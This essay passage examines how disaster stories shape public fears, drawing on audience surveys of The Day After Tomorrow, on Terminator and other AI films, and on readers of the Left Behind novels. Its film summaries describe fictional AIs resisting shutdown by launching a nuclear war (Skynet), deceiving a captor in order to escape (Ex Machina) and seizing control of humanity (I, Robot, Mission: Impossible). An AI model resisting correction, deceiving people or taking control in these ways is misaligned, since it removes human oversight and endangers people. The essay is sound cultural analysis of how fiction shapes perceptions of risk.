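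### *The Day After Tomorrow* and its audiences

In Roland Emmerich's film, warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic. Within days, tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a giant wave floods Manhattan, and the northern half of the world freezes. The American vice president has ignored a climate scientist's warning. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the plot with what scientists thought at the time. According to the paper, a shutdown of the current was contested but could not be ruled out, a new ice age was very improbable or false, and the storms that freeze people where they stand were false.

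Predictions about *The Day After Tomorrow* were more divided than those in 1983. Al Gore and many environmental groups saw a chance to talk about the real problem, while many climate scientists feared that its silly plot would lead the public to dismiss the whole subject. People have since raised the same concern about *The Terminator*, and researchers were able to test it for the 2004 film.

The main American study was Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which reported two national surveys, one from the week before the film's release and one from four weeks later. The second included extra filmgoers so that he could compare them with everyone else. In a later article, *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reported that 83% of those who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Filmgoers were also more convinced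 that climate change was real, more supportive of climate policy, and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. These differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors.

Part of the 11-point gap may still be a selection effect. How much depends on why people went to the film, which researchers asked in two European studies. In Germany, 36% of the filmgoers whom Reusswig and colleagues surveyed gave interest in the climate as a reason. In Norwich, England, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, found that only 5% had come because they were interested in films about the climate or the environment, while 74% had liked the trailer. Part of this difference may come from what the interviewers told people. The German team said that a climate research institute was running the survey, whereas the Norwich team named only their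 university, so as not to look like environmentalists.

Lowe and colleagues dealt with selection better by questioning the same people before and after the film. They approached filmgoers at five screenings and got complete answers from 301. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, and most researchers would call it a small effect. About 61% of people gave the same answer both times, 26% were more concerned after the film and 12% were less concerned.

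Concern about species loss and radioactive waste also rose, though the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not clearly change. So the film seems to have made people more anxious about the environment in general. When asked what they would do, 44% said they already did something about climate change and would try to do more, and fewer than 5% said there was no point.

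A third team, led by Andrew Balmford at Cambridge, questioned some filmgoers before the film and others after it, and published the results as a letter in *Science*. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog post, those who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but understood the science less well. Because the money was imaginary, the answers may overstate what people would really spend. But the study avoided a weakness of the Norwich and German surveys, which questioned the same people twice and so let them adjust their second answers to fit their first.

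Leiserowitz's findings on the science were similar to Balmford's. Americans who had seen the film were more likely than those who hadn't to believe that warming could cause a new ice age, and he counts this among the ways the film changed how people thought the climate works. This is good evidence that people learn from disaster films, though what these viewers learned was largely wrong.

### Whether the silly plot made the real danger seem less likely

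In the two studies that asked the same people twice, belief in the danger fell after the film. Norwich filmgoers rated how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime at 5.55 on an eight-point scale before the film and 5.32 after. The drop was larger in Germany, where Reusswig and colleagues matched the answers of 1,118 filmgoers in six cities and found that the share who called climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%.

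Most of these Germans still believed in climate change. Of the 461 people who had chosen "very probable" before the film, half moved down one step to "rather probable", and only 17 moved further down. Across the whole audience, the share who thought climate change improbable rose from 9.1% to 11.4%. Chance is not a good explanation for the shift from "very" to "rather" probable, because random changes in people's answers should go up about as often as down, and 230 people moved down while only 63 moved the other way.

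Only about 10% of the German viewers thought the film was purely fictional, and about 80% thought it exaggerated a sound core of science. These answers don't fit well with the idea that viewers dismissed climate change as fantasy along with the film. Reusswig and colleagues suggest instead that viewers expected slow warming in distant countries, and the film showed them an ice age arriving in New York within days. When the questionnaire then asked about "climate change", some of them had the ice age in mind and were less sure it would happen. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

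Some people in Norwich were dismissive of the film. Lowe and colleagues held focus groups with 11 filmgoers a month later, and one repeatedly said that the world cannot freeze in a day. Another compared the film to *28 Days Later*, a horror film after which he had spent a month planning how to protect his family from zombies. He seems to have thought a lot about both disasters without expecting either. Others complained that they could not tell where the science stopped, and some said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

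But the doubts about likelihood didn't make people in either country less willing to act. In Germany, 82% thought the film's message was that people should save the climate to avoid a disaster, while 10% thought it was that nothing could be done. The share who considered climate protection expensive but necessary rose from 62% to 71%, mostly because fewer people thought it would be cheap. The scientists who feared that viewers would dismiss the subject were therefore right only about a small loss of certainty. If *The Terminator* works the same way, someone could leave it more worried about AI but less sure that anything will happen.

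The American results seem to conflict with this, since Leiserowitz found that filmgoers were more convinced that climate change was real. Selection could explain some of the difference. The audiences also held different beliefs beforehand. Nine in ten of the Germans already thought climate change was probable, so the film had few people left to convince and many who could lose some confidence. In the United States, where the president's party was often sceptical of the science, the film may have been the first thing to make some viewers take the idea seriously. Nobody ran the same before-and-after survey in both countries to settle the question.

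### How long the effects lasted and how many people they reached

The best evidence on duration comes from Germany, where Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of the filmgoers about four weeks later. The 99 people who answered the question about climate change all three times replied as follows:

| How probable is climate change? | Before the film | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
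| Very probable | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Rather probable | 44 | 62 | 54 |
| Improbable | 7 | 7 | 12 |

The loss of certainty had mostly persisted, and slightly more people now thought climate change unlikely. But these later answers came from a small number of volunteers who had given their phone numbers. The team also had no control group, for lack of time and money, so other climate news could have influenced the answers.

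Worry seems to have faded faster. Members of the Norwich focus groups said the urgency they felt after the film had faded within a month, as daily life took over. Some had started to recycle more, which does little about climate change, and others had wanted to act but did not know how. Only eleven people took part, too few to estimate how common these reactions were.

Website traffic is a more objective measure of attention. Leiserowitz and Philip Hart tracked six sites about global warming and found that traffic was higher than usual from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Publicity must have caused the early rise, since the public could not yet see the film, much as the controversy over *The Day After* seems to have affected people who never watched it.

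The film's reach also limited its effect on national opinion. According to Leiserowitz, about 10% of Americans saw it in cinemas. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap in concern between filmgoers and others, it would have raised concern nationwide by only about one point, too little for an ordinary national poll to detect.

National concern about global warming rose later, but the film can explain only a small part of the increase. Gallup (2007) found that the share of Americans who were highly concerned grew by ten points between 2004 and 2006, and by another five to 41% in March 2007. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. Gallup had also measured 40% in April 2000, four years before Emmerich's film, so concern was mostly returning to its earlier level.

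### What carries over to films about AI

In both 1983 and 2004, films changed how people felt about a danger more easily than what they thought the government should do about it. *The Day After* made people gloomier but did not change support for a nuclear freeze. *The Day After Tomorrow* increased support for action, at least in what people told interviewers, but the measured changes were small and the sense of urgency was short-lived. In both cases the publicity reached people who never saw the film. American filmgoers were more worried about climate change and thought it more likely, while filmgoers in Norwich came out more concerned about it but less inclined to expect it in their own lifetime.

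Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before *The Day After* appeared, and scientists had been measuring the warming of the planet for decades before *The Day After Tomorrow*, so a viewer who doubted either film could still find good reasons elsewhere to take the danger seriously. By contrast, when *The Terminator* came out in 1984, no computer could do anything like what Skynet does, and most of the film's audience had never heard a scientist warn that one might. With so little other information, viewers may have relied more on the film for their idea of the danger from AI, or found it easier to dismiss the danger along with the film.

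## Skynet and other hostile machines on screen since 1984

### What Skynet does in the first two films

Skynet never appears on screen in *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, describes it to Sarah Connor, a waitress, while they hide in a car. In his account, the military connected new defence computers to everything and trusted them to run it all. The network "got smart", saw all people as a threat, not just those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war that followed, machines from automated factories hunted the survivors and herded most of them into camps, until John Connor taught the prisoners to fight.

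By 2029 the humans have won. As a last resort, Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot with a metal skeleton under living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she can become John's mother. The resistance sends Reese to protect her. Most of the film is a chase through Los Angeles, and the war appears in a few minutes of dialogue and some short scenes in the ruins.

James Cameron, who directed both films, gave Skynet a fuller history in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). This time a Terminator that the resistance has captured and reprogrammed tells Sarah what will happen:

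1. A company called Cyberdyne becomes the military's largest supplier of computer systems. Its computers fly stealth bombers without crews, and their record is perfect.
2. Congress pays for Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. People no longer make the decisions in strategic defence.
3. Skynet learns at a "geometric rate", so its knowledge multiplies instead of growing by even steps. On 29 August it becomes self-aware.
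4. Its operators panic and try to switch it off.
5. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America. Three billion people die, and the war with the robots begins.

In the 1984 film, Skynet attacks without anyone trying to switch it off, because it has judged people to be a threat. A viewer could conclude that any sufficiently clever machine would do the same. In the 1991 film, it attacks when its operators try to shut it down, as HAL does in Clarke's novel. Their worst mistake came weeks earlier, when they gave nuclear weapons to a system they might not be able to stop. Reason's *The Terminator*, a magazine review that sums up the whole series, omits the shutdown attempt from its summary, in which Skynet becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks.

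### Whether anyone can prevent the war

The plot of the first film suggests that the future is fixed, even though Reese brings Sarah a message from her son John that "the future is not set". Reese and Sarah conceive John, so Skynet's attempt to prevent his birth causes it. At the end, Sarah, now pregnant, drives into the Mexican desert with a storm ahead, to prepare for a war she still expects.

In the second film, Sarah tries to prevent the war. Cyberdyne is developing a new processor from the wreckage of the first Terminator, and she sets out to kill the engineer in charge, Miles Dyson. She wounds him but can't bring herself to kill him in front of his family. When Dyson learns where his work will lead, he helps her destroy it and dies doing so. Sarah ends the film with some hope. The solution is simple because only one company has the technology and its chief engineer changes his mind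 in one evening.

Later sequels removed this hope. In *Terminator 3* (2003) Sarah's efforts have only postponed the war, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) Skynet is gone but a different military AI has turned on humanity in much the same way. This was probably for commercial reasons, since a series about Skynet can't easily continue once somebody has prevented it. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, quotes the director Lana Wachowski on how studios approve new films by looking at past ones. The report uses this to explain why the Terminator series has kept shaping the public's idea of AI since 1984.

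*The Terminator* took about $78 million in cinemas worldwide, and *Terminator 2* took about $520 million, more than any other film of 1991. Many more people therefore bought tickets for the story in which ordinary people prevent the catastrophe with the help of a friendly Terminator. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a chapter in a 2026 textbook, Curtin argues that most viewers nevertheless remember the apocalypse and the dangerous machines. That may be right, but the chapter offers no evidence for it.

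The survivors' name for the nuclear strike, "Judgment Day", first appears in the 1991 sequel, but the first film had already borrowed from the Bible. A stranger tells a young woman that she will bear a son who will save humanity, and the son's initials are J.C. The Terminator kills other women called Sarah Connor in phone book order, much as Herod killed the infant boys of Bethlehem to get rid of one. The story also resembles Revelation, in which a dragon waits to devour a woman's newborn son and she escapes into the wilderness.

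The machines also burned a barcode onto Reese's arm with a laser. It looks much like the mark in the rumour about the computer in Brussels. Cameron need not have heard that rumour, since American supermarkets were full of barcodes by 1984 and a number on a camp prisoner's arm recalls Auschwitz. But an evangelical viewer who had grown up on *A Thief in the Night* would have found much of this familiar. The Terminator films have no Rapture, though, and John Connor saves people by organising an army.

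### What goes wrong in later films

In *The Matrix* (1999), which grossed more than $460 million, machines have already defeated humanity. They keep people in pods, live off their body heat and electricity, and feed them a simulation of ordinary life so that they never notice. A leader of the few free humans says that people created AI early in the twenty-first century. He says nobody knows who struck first in the war that followed, but that people blotted out the sun to cut off the machines' solar power. The film shows the defeat vividly but barely explains how it happened.

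*I, Robot* (2004) borrows Asimov's laws of robotics and his idea that machines might carry them too far. A central computer called VIKI concludes that people will destroy themselves through war and pollution, and that it must control humanity to protect it. VIKI sends robots into the streets to enforce a curfew, and Will Smith's character fights them. The machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" reason in a similar way, but they quietly move their opponents out of important jobs.

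The disaster in *Ex Machina* (2014) is much smaller. Nathan, the head of a technology company, builds a robot called Ava, keeps her locked up in his remote house, and invites a young programmer to judge whether she has a mind. Nathan is really testing whether she can use the programmer to escape. She does, leaving Nathan dead and the programmer locked inside. Nathan gave Ava a reason to deceive people and then underestimated how well she would do it.

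In *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer at a toy company builds a lifelike doll for her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from physical and emotional harm. She sets no clear limits on how it may do so, and her employer rushes to launch it. The doll's victims include a neighbour's dog, a bully and the neighbour, and in the end it attacks the engineer. Its goal sounds kind, so the film illustrates a badly specified instruction better than the Terminator films do.

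The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, which began as an American cyberweapon. An early version sank the Russian submarine on which American intelligence had planted it. The Entity then spread through the world's networks, where it can fake almost any digital record, and governments compete to control it rather than destroy it. In the second film it takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. Together the two films grossed nearly $1.2 billion.

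In most of these stories people cause the trouble, by handing over too much control, giving a careless instruction or building a weapon. But these causes take up little of the plot. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, ran synopses of 113 AI films through software that groups passages by shared vocabulary. The largest group, with 27% of the text that the software could classify, came mainly from the Terminator series, and its typical words included "gun", "shoot", "truck" and "window". Another group, which included *Colossus* and *WarGames*, had typical words such as "computer", "military", "president" and "system", but made up only 8% of the text.

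Those percentages describe the text of synopses, not screen time, and a chase may take more words to summarize than a conversation. Still, they fit *The Terminator*, in which a viewer could follow almost every scene without remembering that the military had put a computer in charge of its missiles.

### Whether AI films are mostly dystopian

Beth Singler, who made a documentary about whether robots should feel pain, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that "the big problem with AI in fiction is dystopia." Many people share her impression, but few have counted how often fiction portrays AI this way.

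*AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Andrew Maynard, 2026) sorts 169 films from 1927 to 2026 by the kind of future they show. The films come from 31 countries, and AI is central to the plot of each. Maynard classed 32% as dystopian, meaning that people suffer in a world much worse than the present one and AI has something to do with it. Another 22% showed the present carrying on with AI added, and 12% showed gradual improvement. The dystopian share has fallen over time. To Maynard's surprise, American films were the least dystopian of the five countries or regions he compared.

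The 32% is probably too low as a measure of how many films end badly, because Maynard has a separate category, "supersession", for films in which AI defeats or displaces humanity. *The Matrix* could belong there on his definitions. The three shares above leave 34% of the films for supersession and four other categories.

His categories also describe the state of the world rather than the machine's behaviour, so a film in which a doll murders several people while society carries on could count as a continuation of the present. He recorded separately whether each film portrays AI as a risk or a benefit, and some films combined a risky AI with an unchanged future.

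Maynard says that the categories are subjective and that someone else might sort the films differently. He built the collection with Claude Code, an AI programming tool he calls a "not-always-reliable research assistant", and he admits that the work falls short of a publishable study. Nobody has peer-reviewed it. The fall in the dystopian share is measured across all countries combined, so it might partly reflect a change in where the films come from. A recount might change the exact figures but probably not the broad result, because 32% is far from a large majority.

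Stat Significant's newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to find films with an AI character among more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries and classify the character as a friend or a foe. The AI was a villain in about half of these films, a share that had hardly changed in seventy years. This is compatible with dystopias becoming rarer, since an AI villain can be defeated before it ruins the world. The article is unreviewed, however, and does not report how often the model was wrong.

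A peer-reviewed count found even more friendly machines. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 108 robots from 134 popular science-fiction films rated above 5 on IMDb. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners. The catalogue includes R2-D2, WALL-E and several models of Terminator, and some of the films are not mainly about AI. Nearly all the films were in English, and the team regretted leaving out Japanese animation, which has a long tradition of friendly robots.

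*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), which argues against inflated claims about AI, cites this count as evidence of a "common plot" in which mistreated machines threaten humanity. Saffari and colleagues do describe films of that kind, but most of the servants in their figures never rebel.

Their finding that 74 of the 108 robots were humanoid is more useful for thinking about AI risk. Of those 74, 68 could interact with people almost as well as another person could. Someone who learned about AI from these films would expect it to have a face, two arms and probably a metal skeleton, but the AI that most people use in 2026 is text or a voice on a phone.

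Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
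| Power over others | AI turning against its makers |

The survey treats the uprising as one of four fears and connects it with a wish for power. Skynet fits this well, because the military builds it to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union or Russia and then becomes Skynet's target. The survey does not include the share of works that were dystopian.

These counts don't support the claim that most AI films are dystopian, if "dystopian" means set in a ruined world. If it means featuring a dangerous machine, a fair guess is that about half are.

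### Why one film can outweigh the average

An average over films counts each one equally, however many people saw it. Suppose studios release ten AI films, and 50 million people see each of the three dystopian ones while 5 million see each of the others. Only 30% of the films are dystopian, but they account for 150 million of the 185 million tickets, or 81%. Real gaps can be larger than this tenfold one. *Terminator 2* earned roughly fourteen times as much as *Ex Machina*, which took about $37 million worldwide, even though tickets were cheaper in 1991.

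Maynard accepts that a Hollywood blockbuster probably influences society far more than a small independent film, but he leaves weighting films by influence to later work. In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) looked only at films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb and linked the live-action dystopias among them to a pessimistic view of technology. The study used nine films as illustrations, too few to estimate proportions.

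Ticket sales also don't count people who know a film without having seen it. The Royal Society report found that many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in 2023 that every early article about his company had used the same Terminator photo, according to Reason. A reader who didn't see the film in 1984 would still have learned to associate AI with a metal skull. If people judge a danger by whatever example comes to mind first, as the theory of availability holds, even many friendly robots in less famous films may have little effect on how they judge AI.

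Reason's review concludes that stories about killer robots have made people more frightened of AI than they should be, but it cites no study of audiences to support this. Counting films, or weighting them by tickets sold, shows which stories people could have absorbed, but not what they came to believe.

### Enemies that people can see and beat

Killer robots are prominent in large part because they work well on screen. Stories need conflict, and the Royal Society report points out that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot. Film and television also need physical characters, because audiences find it easiest to follow human actors in human dramas. A humanoid robot gives an actor such as Arnold Schwarzenegger a part to play, which a computer network destroying the world from a server room would not.

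The Entity is a difficult villain to put on screen because it has no body. The Stat Significant article complains that the first hour of *The Final Reckoning* is surprisingly talky, with characters explaining in scene after scene what the Entity is planning. The film-makers also added a human villain, Gabriel, to give Tom Cruise an opponent for physical fights, such as the one on the roof of a train.

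The heroes also need a chance of winning. Skynet can plan a nuclear war in a microsecond and invent a time machine, yet it loses to hungry people with rifles. A real system that capable, if it wanted everyone dead, would have little reason to build humanoid robots and give them guns. But if Skynet had released a pathogen and waited, there would be no resistance for John Connor to lead, and so no film. Most of the other machines also lose, or at least suffer a serious defeat, though Ava in *Ex Machina* escapes completely.

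A gradual loss of control, like the one Samuel Butler described in 1863, is harder to film because there is no single moment when it happens. Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) comes close to showing one. Its humans live on a spaceship where machines do everything for them, and they have grown too fat and comfortable to walk. But the film still ends with a fight, in which the captain has to get to his feet and switch off the ship's autopilot because it refuses to take the passengers home.

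## The Left Behind novels and their readers since 1995

In the *Left Behind* novels, God sends the disaster, so nobody can stop it. Tim LaHaye, a retired Baptist pastor from the San Diego area, based the order of events on his reading of prophecy, and Jerry Jenkins, a former sportswriter, wrote the books. They published sixteen between 1995 and 2007. Twelve run from the Rapture to the return of Christ, three cover the years before the Rapture, and the last describes the thousand years of peace after his return.

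### From the disappearances to the return of Christ

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Christian Thriller Series Marches Onward to Mainstream*, LaHaye got the idea for the series on a plane, where he noticed the married pilot flirting with one of the cabin crew. He wondered what would happen to such a man in the Rapture. The first novel opens with such a pilot, Rayford Steele, who is flying over the Atlantic when many of his passengers vanish, leaving their clothes in their seats. At home he finds that his wife and young son have vanished too. He becomes a Christian, as do his daughter Chloe, the journalist Buck Williams and a pastor who had never really believed what he preached, and together they form a group called the Tribulation Force.

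Meanwhile Nicolae Carpathia, a charming Romanian politician, takes over the United Nations by promising peace. He turns it into a world government called the Global Community, with its capital in Iraq, and persuades most countries to give up their weapons. Carpathia is the Antichrist, and his treaty with Israel starts the seven years of the Tribulation. When some Americans rebel, he bombs their cities. Earthquakes, demonic locusts and other judgments from Revelation kill a large part of humanity. Halfway through the Tribulation, an assassin kills Carpathia, who comes back to life three days later, possessed by Satan. In the twelfth book, his armies gather to destroy the remaining believers. Jesus returns, kills the soldiers by speaking, and throws Carpathia into a lake of fire.

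The heroes know roughly what is coming because their pastor has explained the prophecies. They rescue people, hide them and try to convert them. Unlike Sarah Connor, who tries to prevent Skynet's war, they never try to prevent the next plague, because in LaHaye's reading of the Bible it has to happen.

### What technology does in the novels

In these books, the mark of the beast is a tiny chip that Carpathia's officials inject under the skin of the forehead or right hand, next to a number that shows which region the wearer comes from. Nobody can legally buy or sell without one, and the government beheads people who refuse it. The chip is an updated version of the laser tattoo in the rumour about the Brussels computer. People who accept it are damned for choosing to be loyal to Carpathia; the chip itself does no harm.

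Revelation also describes an image of the beast that speaks and demands worship. A writer in the 1990s could easily have made this a machine, but in the novels it is a giant statue with a supernatural voice. Gribben and Sweetnam (2011) point out in the essay collection *Left Behind and the Evangelical Imagination* that the series also keeps Revelation's judgments, such as the plagues, supernatural, while earlier dispensationalists were happy to read them as nuclear war or military hardware.

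Carpathia's government and the heroes' Tribulation Force both use computers. The regime watches its citizens, and a believer inside the palace plants listening devices so the Tribulation Force can spy on the government. The heroes also use mobile phones and publish their teaching online. After their pastor dies, they treat the notes on his laptop as the authority on what prophecy means. In *The Rising* (2005), a prequel, Carpathia turns out to be a product of genetic engineering.

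None of these machines has aims of its own. A reader who took the novels as a guide to real dangers would have good reason to fear a government that could cut off anyone's money, but hardly any to fear a computer that disobeyed its operators.

### How many copies, and when

The series started slowly outside Christian bookshops. Christianity Today's *Apocalyptic Sales Out of This World* (1999) reported that it had sold nearly 3.5 million copies by early 1999, when the fifth book came out. The Los Angeles Times put the total at about 18 million by June 2000. The seventh book had just entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number one, even though the list excluded sales at Christian bookshops, which the publisher said added another 30% to 40%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Apocalyptic* reported more than 35 million copies by August 2002, and Gribben and Sweetnam give 60 million for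 1995 to 2005.

Later sales figures are inconsistent. *About those 'Left Behind' readers*, a column from George W. Bush's presidency, puts sales at 70 million, but a common figure for 2016 is 65 million. Total sales can't fall, so the people counting must have included different things. Some may have added the forty short novels for children, the comic books or the foreign editions. A reasonable estimate for the main series is 60 to 70 million, but it is only a rough one.

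The figure of 60 million for the Left Behind novels is a count of copies, and most people who like a series buy more than one book. If the average buyer bought six, that would mean ten million buyers. Lending would raise the number of readers above that, and unread gifts would lower it.

Sales soared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and the ninth book became the bestselling novel of that year. Sales totals suggest a smaller jump than "soared" implies. Between early 1999 and June 2000 the series sold roughly 900,000 copies a month. Over the next 26 months, which include the attacks, it averaged about 650,000. Sales could still have risen steeply in the autumn of 2001, and the earlier count may have left out some editions. But the books were already selling extremely fast before the attacks, and some people in the trade credited "millennium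 fever" at the time. The publisher was also spending $3.5 million on marketing in 2000, more than twice what it had spent the year before.

Whatever the size of the jump, real events led people to read a story about the end of the world. If *Left Behind* readers turned out to be more anxious than other people, the reason could therefore be that anxious people were more likely to pick up the books.

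The films reached far fewer people than the novels. *Left Behind: The Movie* (2000), with Kirk Cameron as the journalist, came out on video before cinemas and had two sequels. Nicolas Cage played the pilot in a new version in 2014, and Kevin Sorbo directed and starred in *Left Behind: Rise of the Antichrist* in 2023. By one count, the series took $18.2 million in cinemas, a small fraction of what *Terminator 2* took. The 2014 film covers little more than the disappearances and the flight, so viewers who knew only that version would not have seen the Antichrist, the world government or the chip.

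### Who read them

Robert Woods and two colleagues ran the largest survey of the novels' readers. Woods taught communications at Spring Arbor University, an evangelical college in Michigan. According to *About those 'Left Behind' readers*, the team posted 33 questions on the publisher's website for the series and received answers from 16,916 people. They then studied a random sample of 1,312 respondents in depth. Nearly 69% were Protestants, evangelical or mainline, and 8.6% were Catholics. The other 22.8% said they practised Islam, Judaism, Buddhism or another world religion.

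That last figure surprised Woods, and it is hard to believe. All non-Christian religions together account for only about 6% of American adults. The three groups also add up to 100%, which leaves no share for readers without a religion. Perhaps the form had no box for them, or perhaps many answers came from abroad. Random sampling doesn't make the results representative of all readers, because everyone sampled had visited a fan website and chosen to fill in a long questionnaire.

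The typical reader in the survey was a married, white, politically conservative evangelical woman from the Bible Belt, aged between her thirties and her fifties. This fits The Christian Science Monitor's report that about half of readers were evangelicals. The people least likely to enjoy the books were male, single, Black or Hispanic, politically progressive, and from the West or the Northeast.

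Readers most often said that they wanted to compare the novels' account of the end times with the Bible's, or that the novels made Revelation understandable. Most thought the novels accurately showed what the Bible teaches, or at least what conservative Christians believe it teaches. Unlike nearly all viewers of *The Terminator*, these readers largely set aside the label "fiction" and took the novels as a guide to prophecy, as evangelicals had taken Lindsey's book.

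### Converts and believers

LaHaye and Jenkins wanted to convert people. "We are using fiction to teach biblical truth," LaHaye told Christianity Today. The publisher's marketing director said many readers had written to say the books made them re-examine their lives and prepare for Christ's return. One person wrote on the series' website that they were closer than ever to finding God. LaHaye and Jenkins later published a collection of such stories, *These Will Not Be Left Behind* (2003).

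Some of the readers who wrote in to say that a Left Behind novel had changed their lives were probably right. But readers who felt nothing had no reason to write, and a publisher has no reason to print letters from people who gave up on the books. If ten million people read the novels and a thousand reported a conversion, their letters would fill several volumes but represent only one reader in ten thousand. The Los Angeles Times noted in 2000 that new converts would be difficult to count and that the people who came to the book signings were evangelicals.

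Amy Frykholm interviewed readers at length for *Rapture Culture* (2004). She argued that the novels gave people a sense of belonging, and described how friends, relatives and fellow churchgoers shared and discussed them. If most people discovered the books this way, they usually already knew somebody who took the Rapture seriously. Long interviews are good for finding out what people do with a story, but the readers who agree to them aren't a representative sample, and Frykholm could not observe what they had believed before reading the novels.

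Woods said that most Christian entertainment only "rocks the flock", though he thought apocalyptic fiction was reaching some new people. By his account, these readers wanted to learn about Christianity and, rather than converting, came away thinking that ordinary Christians believe what the novels teach about the end times, which many don't. This was an impression, as his team still planned to study how the books affected readers' beliefs.

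National polls can't show how much influence the Left Behind novels had, because pollsters kept changing the question. In 2002, 59% of Americans told *Time* and CNN that they believed the prophecies in Revelation. In 2012, 13% told the Public Religion Research Institute that the world would end in their lifetime as Revelation predicts. In March 2020, during the first weeks of the pandemic, 35% agreed that "we are very likely entering the prophesied 'end times'", according to *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020), a Religion in Public blog post by the political scientists who ran the survey.

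On this evidence, the books mostly confirmed what readers already believed and gave those beliefs characters and a plot. This conclusion is weak because nobody questioned the same readers before and after they read the books.

### Objections, and what the authors said to them

Many of the objections came from other Christians. Some disputed the timetable, especially when Jesus would return. Gribben and Sweetnam make a deeper objection from within evangelical theology, that the novels contain little about the cross and don't coherently explain why believers suffer. The novels' characters also leave reading the Bible to experts, although evangelicals have always wanted everyone to read it for themselves. Catholic critics objected that the pope who disappears in the Rapture had shown interest in Luther's ideas, while his successor leads a false world religion. LaHaye and Jenkins answered that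 the books were not anti-Catholic and had many faithful Catholic readers. Woods did find some Catholic readers, but they made up less than a tenth of his sample, while Catholics are about a fifth of American adults.

Others worried about the politics. LaHaye had argued since 1980 that an elite of secular humanists controlled American institutions and hoped to build a socialist world government from the United Nations. Tom Sine, an evangelical writer, told The Christian Science Monitor that the novels presented the same ideology more subtly, so readers took it in without noticing. Jenkins didn't deny having a message. He compared himself to the novelist John Irving, who had used his Oscar speech to point out that his work supported abortion rights. Jenkins said he disagreed with Irving but respected him for not pretending his work had no message.

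There is some evidence that the suspicion of international bodies is real. Chaudoin and colleagues found that American evangelicals supported domestic climate policies about as much as other people did but were significantly less supportive of international ones. A belief that links world government with the Antichrist could explain this, but so could a dislike of the United Nations, which is common even among conservatives who have never read a prophecy novel. Whatever the cause, any danger that countries can only deal with together would meet the same resistance.

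The most personal complaints come from adults who grew up with the Rapture and describe coming home as children to an empty house and concluding that God had taken their family and left them. Some call this fear "rapture anxiety" and say it lasted into adulthood. They blame *A Thief in the Night* and *Left Behind*, among other things, and *Left Behind* also had a series for children. Nobody seems to know how common the fear is. People who have it are often reluctant to admit it, since only sinners are supposed to fear judgment, and those who speak up later have often left their church and look back with some anger. They also heard about the Rapture from parents and preachers, so it is hard to say how much the novels added to the fear.

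LaHaye generally answered complaints about cruelty by saying that the hard times ahead are part of God's loving plan to bring everyone to him. That answer may not comfort an anxious nine-year-old. Such a child is an odd case in risk perception, vividly picturing and intensely fearing a catastrophe that no law or treaty could prevent, where the only useful precaution is to make sure of one's own salvation.

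That leads to the charge of fatalism, because if God has already set the date of the end, there seems little reason to spend money on problems that would arrive later. Political scientists have tested this idea in the case of climate change.

### End-times belief and climate policy

Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future*, argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits later. For example, someone who thinks the world has a 5% chance of ending each year gives it about a 21% chance of lasting thirty years, so a benefit thirty years away is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth to someone who expects no end.

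The study used a 2007 national survey in which people rated, on a four-point scale, their agreement that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent "catastrophic loss of life for future generations". It compared people who believed in the Second Coming with people who did not, controlling for political ideology, belief in the Bible's authority, demographic traits and distrust of the media, which stood in for doubts about climate science. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* quotes the result that belief in the Second Coming cut the probability of strongly agreeing "by more than 12 percent" and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10. These are probably percentage points. In that case, if 40% of non-believers strongly agreed, fewer than 28% of otherwise similar believers would. Without the political controls, the effect was almost 20%, according to Nature World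 News (2013), so politics accounted for a good part of the raw gap.

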